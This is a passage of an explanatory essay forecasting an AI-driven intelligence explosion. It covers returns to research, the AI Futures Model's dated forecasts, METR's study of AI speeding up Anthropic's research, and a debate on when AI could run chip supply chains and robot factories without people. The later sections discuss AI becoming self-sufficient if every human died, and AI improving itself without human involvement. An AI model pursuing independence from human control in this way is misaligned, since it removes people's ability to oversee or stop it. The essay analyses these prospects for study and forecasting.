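The later loops are slower but more likely to speed up. In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, and acceleration requires only one. The figure for thinking work alone would be lower, and it will fall as chips near their physical limits. In chip production, the returns hardly depend on new ideas, because twice as many robots can build about twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then pushes r above 1, unless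 raw materials become much harder to extract.

New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but replacing the existing stock takes much longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months when Davidson and colleagues wrote, which suggests it would take about a year to make as many chips as already existed. A company could get enough for its largest training runs sooner by taking chips from other uses.

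This makes it hard to predict that progress will fizzle out permanently. Someone who thinks r for software is 0.5 should expect progress to jump when AI takes over the research, slow as the easy gains run out, and perhaps pick up again a few years later when better chips arrive in large numbers. The new chips would also allow more software improvements. Such a takeoff could be as large as a software explosion, but the rest of the world would have years to notice it.

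### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to put dates on the software loop. Only some of its 33 parameters are based on data. Its main inputs are the growth of a leading company's compute and staff, the trend in METR's "time horizon" (the length of coding task that AI can complete), and estimates of how good AI's research taste is. The forecasters run the model many times with different values to get a range of outcomes.

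The model moves through three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder. This lets a company run experiments faster, but it soon runs short of compute for them, so further gains in coding matter less and less. In the second stage, AI develops research taste, until a Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human and can do all the research. In the third, AI improves itself without people, first overtaking top experts in nearly every field and then reaching superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence means AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice their lead over the median professional.

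Since compute limits the number of experiments, the fastest takeoffs usually depend on taste. If only AI's taste improved, each doubling of its research speed would take 20% longer than the last under the forecasters' median values. By the formula above, that corresponds to an r of about 0.8. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get shorter.

The gap from Automated Coder to superintelligence therefore varies widely. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of a gap under one year and a 43% chance of one under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mostly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. He thought hardware might still get AI to superintelligence within three years if the software loop stalled. He made this adjustment by judgement alone, and it is as large as many of the disagreements between forecasters.

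Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff predictions less than its date for the Automated Coder. In the simulations, an early Automated Coder tends to go with a fast takeoff, because the same settings make AI more useful both before and after that point. Kokotajlo questioned this pattern. He suspected that a later Automated Coder might bring an even faster takeoff, because companies would have vast amounts of compute by then.

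### From AI 2027 to the end of 2026

The same group's much bolder scenario from April 2025, *AI 2027*, went from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. For the takeoff forecast behind it, the group listed a series of milestones, guessed how long human researchers alone would need to get from each to the next, and divided by how much AI would speed them up. The forecast assumed no growth in compute, and in it each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. That implies an r of about 2, well above Davidson and Houlden's central estimate. The group derived r crudely, from its guess about the first gap between milestones.

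In the December model, only 17% of simulations had doublings that shortened so quickly. The main reason was a lower estimate of how fast AI acquires taste, based on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. The forecast date for automated coding also moved three to five years later. About two years of that delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated. The earlier model did not properly account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated the help.

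Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they thought 75% was more accurate.

Their dates for the Automated Coder then moved earlier with each revision.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
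|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But Kwa had pointed out in February that changing one parameter, which sets whether the trend in time horizons bends upwards, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

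By August, Lifland and colleagues had come to prefer forecasting by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, where 1 means no help at all. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Forecasts based on time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates. Even so, Lifland left a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

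The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's report on Anthropic that AI had already sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They discarded every simulation that didn't match the new figure, and in the rest the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

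The February date deserves the least weight. The surviving simulations were among the fastest runs of a model that had just failed badly, and they are reliable only if it failed because its settings were too cautious. If the model left out something important, such as a one-off gain that made progress temporarily easier, its fastest runs could be wrong about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

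The simpler extrapolations don't depend on those simulations but still point to a Superhuman AI Researcher within about two years. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down. But the extrapolations rely on much the same recent evidence from Anthropic, including its staff's estimates of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

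## Whether AI research is already accelerating

Most of that evidence comes from a single investigation. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

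### Two years of progress in one

METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR included models Anthropic never released, dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. After October 2025, the index rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as before, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

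Growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, can explain why the index was already rising but not why it started rising faster. Figures that Anthropic gave METR show that compute was still growing, but no faster than before. Since compute's contribution didn't speed up, the rest of the research process must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. If compute had accounted for half of the old pace, for example, everything else must now contribute 2.8 times as much as it used to.

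"Everything else" includes hiring, which one researcher told METR was probably the biggest factor (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The 80% figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. If it is right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their model.

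The 1.9 depends quite a lot on which models and assumptions go into it.

| Method | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| A one-off jump at Claude Mythos, then a steeper slope | 1.63 |

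The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, METR got the much wider range in the fourth row by trying other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

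The last row comes from a reader's refit of METR's graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) expected a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest class of model, and a moderate acceleration afterwards from using Mythos internally. That combination fits the points well, but a jump alone doesn't, because the unreleased models that followed kept scoring above the old trend.

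Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it would not necessarily strengthen the case that AI research is accelerating.

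Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

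### Twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR gave these polls very little weight. People voted with emoji reactions, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. Presumably, though, the skipped ideas were often the less promising ones.

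METR (2026) gave further reasons for caution in a July analysis of Anthropic's code output. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would otherwise have written, which is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code. Because research also depends on compute, METR guessed that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double.

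If that relationship continued to higher levels, a real twelvefold gain would make research about four times as fast, which is twice what the index shows, and the polls would be badly inflated. But with the midpoint values in Kwa's model, where labour matters much less, a twelvefold gain speeds research up by only 1.7 times, and the polls could be accurate. An index reading of about two could therefore mean either that AI helps researchers less than they think, or that it helps them enormously but they are short of chips. The second would make a software-only intelligence explosion less likely than the first would, because a huge increase in labour would have produced only a small speedup.

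Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a better survey would question employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift" and have thought about forecasting, even if they weren't representative.

Controlled trials avoid the problem of self-reports but have suffered from selection bias. METR timed open-source developers working with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers who had also taken part in its earlier study now took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took only 4% less. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. This problem will get worse as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will be willing to work without it.

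### What OpenAI and Google report

Google DeepMind found no comparable acceleration. In October 2026 it reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal capability index was still rising at a steady rate. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to extra compute and organisational investment.

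Google also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure measures autonomy more than speed, because a change that once took a programmer a day would still count towards the 88% if the programmer now spent only ten minutes directing it. The steady index is much better evidence against an acceleration at Google.

But about six weeks later, Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had told the *Financial Times* that Google was developing models faster because of advances in recursive self-improvement. He may have meant only that AI helps Google's researchers, which the October report doesn't deny. The pace may also really have changed, since Google had released several new models in the meantime. Still, an executive explaining a company's comeback has reasons to choose an exciting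 explanation, and without a new measurement the October figures deserve more weight.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were therefore more successful at the longer tasks in October than at the shorter ones in March. Their abilities were still very uneven, with a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

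OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Those are large shares to give up for a tool, but they are well short of Cotra's parity, the point at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing all the researchers.

Naam reads the company data much more sceptically. In September 2026 he argued that the tasks AI could automate were still short and that returns were diminishing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he adds that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to grade them, whereas real work is messier.

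Naam's objection is fairly consistent with OpenAI's figures. Agents now sometimes finish tasks that would take most of a working day, but a forecast based on 80% reliability depends on how often they fail. At a success rate of 46%, somebody has to check everything and redo more than half of it. This is a good reason to doubt that research will soon run without people. It is a weaker objection to METR's finding, because METR also found that AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Naam's argument also uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less of this kind than OpenAI.

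### Choosing experiments

Better research taste could partly make up for a shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models' taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model couldn't do well just by being a better programmer.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

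This matters more for the software loop than another measurement of coding speed would. Suppose a company gets 2.3 times as much out of every experiment, which we treat as equivalent to having 2.3 times the compute. In Kwa's model, at its midpoint values, this would speed up research by nearly 80%. Multiplying labour by 2.3 instead would speed it up by only about 20%.

But eight tasks are a small sample, and ten months of data contain only about three doublings. The recruited experts may also be worse at choosing experiments than the best people at a leading company, who have learned from training runs that outsiders never see. And an experiment small enough to repeat for a benchmark may be a poor test of ideas that only work in very large models.

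A different test suggests that AI's judgement is less impressive when there is no result to optimise. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labelled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other human researchers agree with the labels about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort, and guessing would give 50%. A model could in principle disagree with the researchers because it was right, but nobody can tell from the score whether that happened. The contrast with TasteVal resembles the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe. AI may become very good at finding the most efficient way to reach a measurable goal before it becomes good at choosing the goal.

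### Faster progress at a higher price

In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model and found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, had already measured this pattern in many industries. For example, doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

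This and METR's finding can both be true, though they may sound like opposites. Suppose a company made one unit of progress last year with 1,000 researchers. This year it makes two, with a workforce that AI has made equivalent to 4,000 researchers. Its yearly progress has doubled, and so has the effort needed for each unit. Chip makers similarly kept up their pace for decades by adding researchers about as fast as the problems got harder.

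Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't rule out a runaway loop either. Even if r were 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, each doubling of software efficiency would take 21% more work than the last. Whether r is above 1 depends on how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

Most 2026 measurements can't settle that, because they don't isolate either software efficiency or research effort. METR's index mixes better software with more training compute, and the polls are a very poor measure of effort. The index is still evidence about the current pace, and OpenAI's success rates and Google's 88% show how much of the work AI can do alone. But a company could score well on all of these with an r of 0.5, or badly with an r of 2.

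Spending data are somewhat more informative. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, while usage at the 90th percentile roughly doubled to $23,000. If usage kept growing at this rate while progress stayed at the same pace, Naam would have a strong case for diminishing returns. But one month's change in usage can't show diminishing returns, partly because researchers may be running experiments whose benefits will come later.

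METR has also tried to measure the cost of an improvement directly. The Decoder describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contestants spend about $2,500 on labour and compute for each 1% they cut from the training time. AI agents often beat people at cheap, simple tasks but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. Repeating METR's calculation as the record time fell would show how fast the cost of an improvement was rising, at least for this small model, which would be directly relevant to r.

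### A one-off boost or a loop

OpenAI's models went through a similar acceleration before coding agents were good enough to cause it. After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the scores of OpenAI's models on the public version of the index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem before answering. The rate of improvement changed once and then stayed roughly constant. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may now be getting the same boost from reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier.

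Epoch AI found more evidence of such a boost. On three of the four measures it examined, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. It found no acceleration on the fourth.

Looking at companies separately also avoids the common mistake of reading faster growth in total revenue as faster growth at each company. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

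On the public data alone, nostalgebraist's explanation is at least as good as METR's. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents heavily, yet its models have not had a second acceleration of the kind that AI assistance should produce. METR partly agrees, since it says other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. The two disagree about whether AI has since become the main cause. METR saw far more evidence, so its view deserves some extra weight, but Anthropic's staff also knew that evidence and could not agree on how much AI contributed.

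If Anthropic keeps up its present pace, that won't settle the question, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. A second acceleration would be stronger evidence. Suppose the part of Anthropic's pace above the historical rate doubled over the next year, taking the total from 1.9 to 2.8 times the historical rate. The index would gain about 35 points that year, compared with 29 if the pace stayed the same. The year's average pace would be 2.3 times the historical rate instead of 1.9, but METR's present interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes both. Another year of scores from one company might not be enough to distinguish a second acceleration from a steady pace.

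Evidence from other companies could show sooner whether AI assistance or reasoning training caused the speedup. If AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI and Google should also speed up again as their agents take on more of the research, even though they already use reasoning training. There is no particular reason to expect another speedup at those companies if reasoning training is the cause.

Even a second acceleration everywhere would not prove that the loop could sustain itself, because it could come from the extra chips companies keep buying. The most direct evidence would be monthly figures for the compute needed to train a model to a fixed score, and for the research labour and experimental compute used to reduce it. If each halving of the required compute came sooner than the last while experimental compute and human staff stayed roughly constant, the software loop would be speeding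 up by itself. But r could still be below 1 if the halvings came sooner only while the company kept adding chips and people. METR saw data on algorithmic efficiency, compute and headcount at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis.

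## From thinking machines to factories that need no people

Even if AI research becomes a runaway loop, it will run in data centres that people build, power and repair. By Cotra's test, AI is self-sufficient if it would keep copying itself even if every human died. Today's AI would fail that test because it would stop when the power went out.

### What would have to run without people

AI systems would have to maintain the power grid, buildings and chips just to keep running. To keep growing once software gains ran out, they would need more chips, and Planned Obsolescence traces that supply chain back to mines that produce very pure quartz. Machines would have to turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers, and construct buildings to house the chips and power stations to run them. Those machines need parts made by other machines, and everything has to be transported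 between sites. Over longer periods, the AI systems would also have to replace raw materials that ran short and protect the grid from geomagnetic storms.

Most of this work is routine, but rare tasks could decide whether the system lasts. Suppose an AI economy has 100 power stations, and each has a 10% chance every year of a fault that no machine can repair. After ten years, about 35 would still be running. The economy could survive that if it built new stations faster than it lost old ones. Machines therefore don't have to master every repair as long as they can replace what they can't fix, though the factories that make the replacements have rare faults too.

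Cotra expects a period before self-sufficiency when robots do most of the physical work, people still do odd jobs, and it isn't clear how replaceable those people are.

### Three routes

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes a sequence in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, and finally manufacturing places individual atoms. Cotra considers similar possibilities but thinks AI might skip the middle stage.

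AI could direct human workers almost immediately, because the workers already exist. The AI works out how to build or repair something, a worker with a camera and an earpiece follows its instructions, and the AI watches and corrects mistakes. A novice could then do jobs that now take years of training. AI would still need people at this stage, but the workers could build the robots that replace them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said she expects AI that beats the best experts at every remote job in the early 2030s. She thinks such AI could control enough machinery to do all the work of making more of itself "within a year, maybe within a couple years".

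General-purpose robots are the second route. Cotra expects physical work to follow the same course as mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with a special method for each, but language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time, from one very broad course of training. Robots that learned in the same way could pick up mining, maintenance and machine building more or less together. That would also deal with a problem raised by Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate. A chip factory depends on thousands of obscure components, and few companies have much reason to design a special machine for each one, but general-purpose robots could do the work without them.

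In the third route, AI systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny machines that copy themselves. This route doesn't need humanlike robots. Cotra imagines something like bacteria that could replicate within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Self-copying on this scale is physically possible, since bacteria do it, but nobody knows how to make a version that could do the work of a chip factory.

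How soon anyone could invent self-copying micro-machines depends on how much AI speeds up technology. Cotra measures this speedup by how many years of progress, at the recent human pace, happen in one calendar year. Suppose the micro-machines would take human researchers 60 years at that pace. The paces below are only examples, chosen to fit the three views that Planned Obsolescence describes in words.

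| View of takeoff | Years of progress per calendar year | Time to invent the machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 40 years |
| Slow | 10 | 6 years |
| Fast | 1,000 | About 3 weeks |

So people who agree about how difficult the invention is could still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

Cotra has also said there is a pretty good chance that the world will see something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050, while most people expect 25. Those 10,000 years don't fit her measure, because they cover everything since people lived as hunter-gatherers, and for most of that time technology changed far more slowly than in the past twenty years.

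Lee doesn't rule out this route, and thinks that clever enough AI would probably find something. But the route might need a technology that takes decades to develop. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, yet we are nowhere near building an artificial bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one. This resembles the argument over whether a chip shortage will hold back AI research, because extra thinking helps less if every experiment takes weeks.

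### Ten years or fifty

Cotra's median estimate for self-sufficient AI is ten years or less, and Lee's is fifty years. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years below 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10–20%.

They disagree more about robots than about AI's mental abilities, since Lee accepts that AI may have the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He thinks going from a working prototype of a robot with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones would take another 10 to 20 years. If that were the last step, his median date of about 2076 would put the prototype somewhere between 2056 and 2066. He must therefore expect most of the fifty years to be spent developing a good enough robot, or working out how to automate tasks that even a good robot can't do.

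Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies. One way to test this is to have a person guide a robot through a task it can't do alone. If the robot succeeds, its body is good enough for that task.

The start-up Physical Intelligence ran something close to this test in April 2026 with π0.7, an AI model for controlling robots. According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), robots using the model succeeded with an air fryer 5% of the time without instructions and 95% of the time when a person guided them. The model also couldn't do a long job, such as making toast, from a single command. These are failures of planning, and a smarter AI could supply the instructions that the person gave.

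The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model got an industrial robot to fold T-shirts with 80% success, although the company had collected no folding data on that robot. Experienced human operators, steering the same robot for the first time, did about as well. This is impressive for the software, but those operators could presumably fold a shirt with their own hands nearly every time, so the robot's arms or controls must have caused some of the failures.

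Robots are also learning from fewer examples. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Generalist taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then swapped the brush for a banana, which the robot also used to sweep. When given a dustpan, the robot pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. The same model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Generalist likens this to drawing out a skill the model almost has already, so one demonstration may not be enough for a task unlike anything in the training data.

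Lee's doubts about robot bodies centre on the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. According to Collier's summary, the roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further and argues that we don't yet have the sensors to record the data a robot would need to learn human dexterity. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that a spin-off from AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has produced more than 15,000 dexterous hands, and that its newest has touch sensors over its whole surface. Such sensors could supply some of the data Brooks says is missing, but having them doesn't mean the hand is as precise or as durable as a human one.

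The evidence from 2026 on robots' minds favours Cotra. She had said that a stagnant year or two in robotics would push her forecast later, but robots improved a lot in a year through the same methods that improved language models. Some of their failures disappeared as soon as someone told them what to do.

### How many robots there are, and what they do

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports about 16,000 installations for all of the previous year. Other counts are lower, partly because they use different definitions. Fortune (2026) cites just over 13,000 for 2025, and the International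 Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 that were taller than 140 cm and intended for professional use.

Cotra asked Lee whether, once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough, it would be right to extrapolate a trend of production doubling every year. The table shows that trend starting from 50,000 robots in 2026, roughly what Counterpoint Research (2026) expected in August. The last column instead uses growth of 70% a year, about what Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies. The firm expects around 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million in 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

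| Total humanoid robots built | If production doubles every year | If it grows 70% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2033 | 2035 |
| 100 million | 2036 | 2039 |
| 1 billion | 2040 | 2043 |

Every date in the table is more than thirty years before Lee's median, so production alone can't explain his forecast unless growth slows a lot. It may well do so, since almost every part of Tesla's humanoid is new and has no existing supply chain, according to Elon Musk.

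Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That rise has begun, but most of these robots do very little that an AI economy would need. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went into entertainment, data collection and research, according to Counterpoint Research, while manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, perhaps because it counts shop assistants and guides as commercial. Theme parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one Chinese company's theme parks by the end of the year.

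Counterpoint's 13% comes to just under 3,000 humanoids sent to factories in six months. Factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, there are about a hundred ordinary robots for every humanoid. Carmakers trying out humanoids usually have fewer than ten, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

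This fits Lee's prediction that companies will mostly buy specialised machines and hire people to do what is left. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than one that walks, and a person can bring it a box of parts. Even a factory that makes humanoids relies on specialised machines. The Chinese company UBTECH opened one in September that can in principle finish a robot every ten minutes, and advertises it as "robots building robots". Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* describes the company's own robots loading, stacking and moving materials. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* adds that specialised machines and human workers still do much of the precision assembly.

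Most of the 400,000 robots that Toyota reportedly plans to deploy from 2028 would be conventional industrial equipment, some of it to replace old machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026).

### Repairs and unwritten know-how

Lee considers durability as big an obstacle as dexterity. A robot that needs a new elbow motor after a week of work can't replace a person who can work for thirty years. If an AI economy needed 100 million robots and each lasted two years, its factories would have to make 50 million a year just to replace those that wore out, about a thousand times the output of 2026.

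Robots could repair one another, but whether a fleet could keep itself running depends on how much labour each repair takes, including making the parts. If a robot runs for 100 hours between faults and each fault takes five hours of robot labour to fix, the fleet spends about 5% of its time on repairs. If each fault takes more than 100 hours, the fleet can't keep up even if it does nothing else. We can't tell from shipment figures whether today's robots need less repair work than that. Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026) is not encouraging. It lists high maintenance costs and a weak business case among the barriers to wider use, and says that many humanoids still need a person to control them remotely.

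Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of us might need decades to restart the chip plants.

Cotra answers that AI companies will already have trained their systems on those jobs, because automating them is profitable, and that future AI will be much better at learning an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error. Her first answer is strong for common tasks. In Lee's story, the experts vanish before anyone has learned what they know, but in Cotra's test the machines are already doing the experts' jobs when the people die.

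Toyota is already trying to transfer this kind of skill. *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028* (Blake, 2026) describes how Toyota workers train a humanoid called ELEY to capture the expertise of master craftsmen. After about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks, ELEY could fold T-shirts almost perfectly. That would be quick enough for a job that comes up every hour. But a fault that occurs once a year in one chip plant would take 1,500 years to provide as many examples, so Cotra's second answer has to cover the rare tasks. GEN-1.5 can copy a single demonstration, which is a step in that direction, though so far only for actions that last a few seconds.

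They also disagreed about how profitable automation would be. Lee doubted that a chip plant would run much faster without its workers. Cotra replied that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply, so the profit would come from building more plants. Lee agreed, but suspected that moving Taiwanese expertise elsewhere might be the main difficulty. If he is right, that could help Cotra's case, because an AI that had learned an experienced engineer's job could run in every new plant at once.

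### The last 1%

Lee's scepticism comes largely from reporting on robots that worked well but spread slowly. Around 2020 he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company is much bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable, that people still had to maintain them, and that the profits were thin.

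The driverless-taxi company Waymo had a different problem. Lee recalls that ten years ago its software already handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which means making a hundredth as many mistakes. A robot that does 1,000 operations a day fails ten times a day at 99% and once every ten days at 99.99%. Generalist's earlier model, GEN-1, raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%, roughly the rate Waymo's software had reached a decade ago on much harder problems.

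In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss why the last failures take so long to remove. Developers have to wait for a system to meet rare situations in the real world, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Factories avoid much of the second problem, because a robot that drops a part in a closed building doesn't endanger the public. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Thin profits should also matter less there, because AI companies will pay so much for chips.

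The first problem remains, although robots can share what they learn. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence announced a service that adapts its latest model to other companies' work, using data they upload from their own robots. If many companies use it and lessons from one kind of robot carry over to others, rare failures would turn up much sooner than in a single fleet. But each customer still has to collect data for its own task, so companies can't yet put these robots straight to work on an unfamiliar job.

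Lee's examples are good evidence against assuming that a working demonstration will be everywhere in five years, but weaker evidence for a median of fifty years. Waymo built a working driverless taxi without AI that could do the work of every engineer on the project. Ten years still looks short for physical industry, but if AI's mental abilities arrive when Lee says they might, a date well before his seems more likely than not.

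### An economy that still needs some hands

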